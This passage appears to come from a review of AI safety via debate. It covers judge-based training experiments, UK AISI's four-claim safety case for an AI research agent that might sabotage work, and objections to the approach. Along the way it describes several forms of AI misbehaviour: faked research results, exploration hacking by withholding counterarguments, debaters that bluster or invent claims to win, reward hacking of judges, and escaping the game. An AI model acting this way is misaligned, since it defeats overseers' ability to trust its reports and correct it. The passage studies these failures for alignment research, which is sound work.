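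The later changes made the test harder. DeepMind's 2024 study added a judge who answers alone with all the material, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. In 2026, the company compared debate with training on the judge's unassisted verdicts and measured whether the solver's own answers improved, which is what developers would want to know. No comparison has yet given both methods equal resources. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate needs more training steps and that, when one model plays both roles, learning one may interfere with learning the other. Using two models would double the memory. More steps would not have helped the lone solver, which got worse with further training, but spending the same money on a stronger judge might have.

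The new measures are also mostly improvements, since macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used, and the Matthews correlation both penalise a judge who approves everything. But researchers can now choose whether to emphasise the solver's results or the judge's. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's correlation with the truth, whatever happens to the solver. Both 2026 training studies are successes for debate if the solver's performance is the main measure, but one is a failure if the judge's is, because its judge got much worse while its solver improved. Researchers could settle which result counts by naming the main measure before training starts.

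### Did the theory guide the experiments?

Bowman described his group's agenda as a fork of older ideas from Irving, Christiano, Amodei and others, and warned his audience that people in AI safety use "debate" for several things besides his version. "Fork" also fairly describes the field as a whole. Experimenters took the hidden text and assigned sides from the 2018 paper but mostly left out the repeated splitting of claims into parts, which gives the theorems their power. In 2025, UK AISI noted that most experiments had used the same set of stories and simple protocols with little recursion.

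Some researchers have worked on both the theory and the experiments, so ignorance of each other's work does not explain the gap between the two. Brown-Cohen worked on the theoretical protocols and on DeepMind's training study. Jacob Pfau co-wrote UK AISI's safety case sketch and the 2026 paper reporting an experiment that selected the best of many sampled arguments.

However, the training study differs from the theory in what the judge decides. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob wins by identifying one wrong step. DeepMind's judge instead decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, so Alice should win even if she reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues explain that a judge who has just learned of a flaw may then have to work out the correct answer from scratch, which is much harder than confirming the flaw and loses some of the advantage that theorists expected.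 The training study therefore did not test the theorems, so its gains are not evidence for them.

Experiments have influenced theory more than theory has influenced experiments. Barnes found an argument she couldn't refute while debating herself about water pipes, and theorists have worked on the problem of such "obfuscated arguments" ever since. Only one published experiment has tried to train models on a prover-estimator game, a format that came from theory, and its models were very small. None of the tricks reported from the larger training runs was an obfuscated argument. The critics won by arguing at length, blustering and making things up, which is easier. UK AISI still lists among its open questions whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted".

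### What a developer would now have to show

The same document states most clearly what must be true for the programme to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research and fears sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code.

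UK AISI breaks the case into four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot do unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim makes this a low-stakes argument, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If the agent takes 20,000 actions in a run and the error limit is 0.1%, developers should expect up to 20 errors. Under the sketch's worst-case assumption, the agent chose all of these errors to work together. The argument succeeds only if effective sabotage would take clearly more than 20 bad actions. As an extra check, another copy of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if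 it passes every time.

Irving and colleagues never promised more than low-stakes safety in the 2018 paper, so the restriction to low stakes is not another retreat. They wrote that debate is not designed to make systems robust in new situations and that they expected it to need other methods. The third and fourth claims cover what they had set aside. The first two correspond to their promises about self-play and honest equilibria, though these claims allow an error rate instead of requiring perfect honesty. None of the four claims covers their promise about capability.

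The first claim has the least support. A model could avoid trying a strategy that training would reward, for instance by always withholding a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. It suggests, among other things, training Bob further while Alice is held fixed and checking whether her reward falls. DeepMind's matches between neighbouring versions of its players suggest that training stabilised, but training can stabilise without reaching the best equilibrium.

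The second claim depends on the people who answer the final questions. Their random mistakes should average out over training, so the danger is mistakes they share. UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. It proposes trial debates in subjects with known answers, although judges who do well in mathematics may do badly where the answers are unknown. A model that imitates the human judges would also have to be trustworthy. Finally, a good researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be right but very hard to defend step by step, a problem familiar from the physics debates.

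UK AISI concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch makes few predictions that could prove wrong, since it mostly lists what would have to be true for the argument to hold. But the list makes missing evidence harder to excuse, because readers could see if a developer relied on debate without supporting one of the assumptions.

### Objections to the whole approach

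Michael, who led the 2023 study, thought in 2024 that strong debaters would make debate worth using for hard tasks, and that producing them would take the kind of investment companies already put into RLHF. He objected to a larger claim he sometimes heard, that solving debate would solve alignment because one could then ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is. He called this a motte and bailey, in which people make the bold claim but, when challenged, fall back on the modest one that debate leads to conclusions a sufficiently careful person would reach.

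He sees two gaps between this and alignment. A person's instructions may not express what they want, and what they want now may not be what they would want after reflection. Debaters also need to know a user's values to tell which arguments matter, and users differ. The objection is sound, and the programme's supporters have largely accepted it. UK AISI excludes value judgements from its safety case and lists the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem. The 2018 paper was more ambitious and opened with the need for AI systems to learn complex human goals. Irving and colleagues did allow that someone might trust debate on questions about cats and dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions.

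A more radical objection is that debaters might try to win by hacking the judge or escaping the game. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) records a late-2021 exchange between the alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers sympathetic to Yudkowsky argued that systems that plan ahead in order to win will eventually think of such strategies, and that systems that don't will be too weak to make the world much safer. Shah replied that people are very capable without pursuing every goal at any cost, and that AI systems might turn out the same way. He offered this as a story in which humanity gets lucky, and did not claim to have a plan that anyone could trust.

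The experiments provide little evidence on this dispute. DeepMind's critics cheated in every way the text allowed, which fits the first half of the dilemma, but the 2018 paper had also warned that a debater might attack the judge or the software. The second half concerns systems far more capable than those tested.

Yudkowsky and Irving debated the subject in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving, who had proposed AI safety via debate eight years earlier, was still working on scalable oversight and was by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. The two began by stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them,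 and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Experiments on debate could not settle that point alone, because a protocol might work well in the laboratory and institutions might still fail to use it properly.
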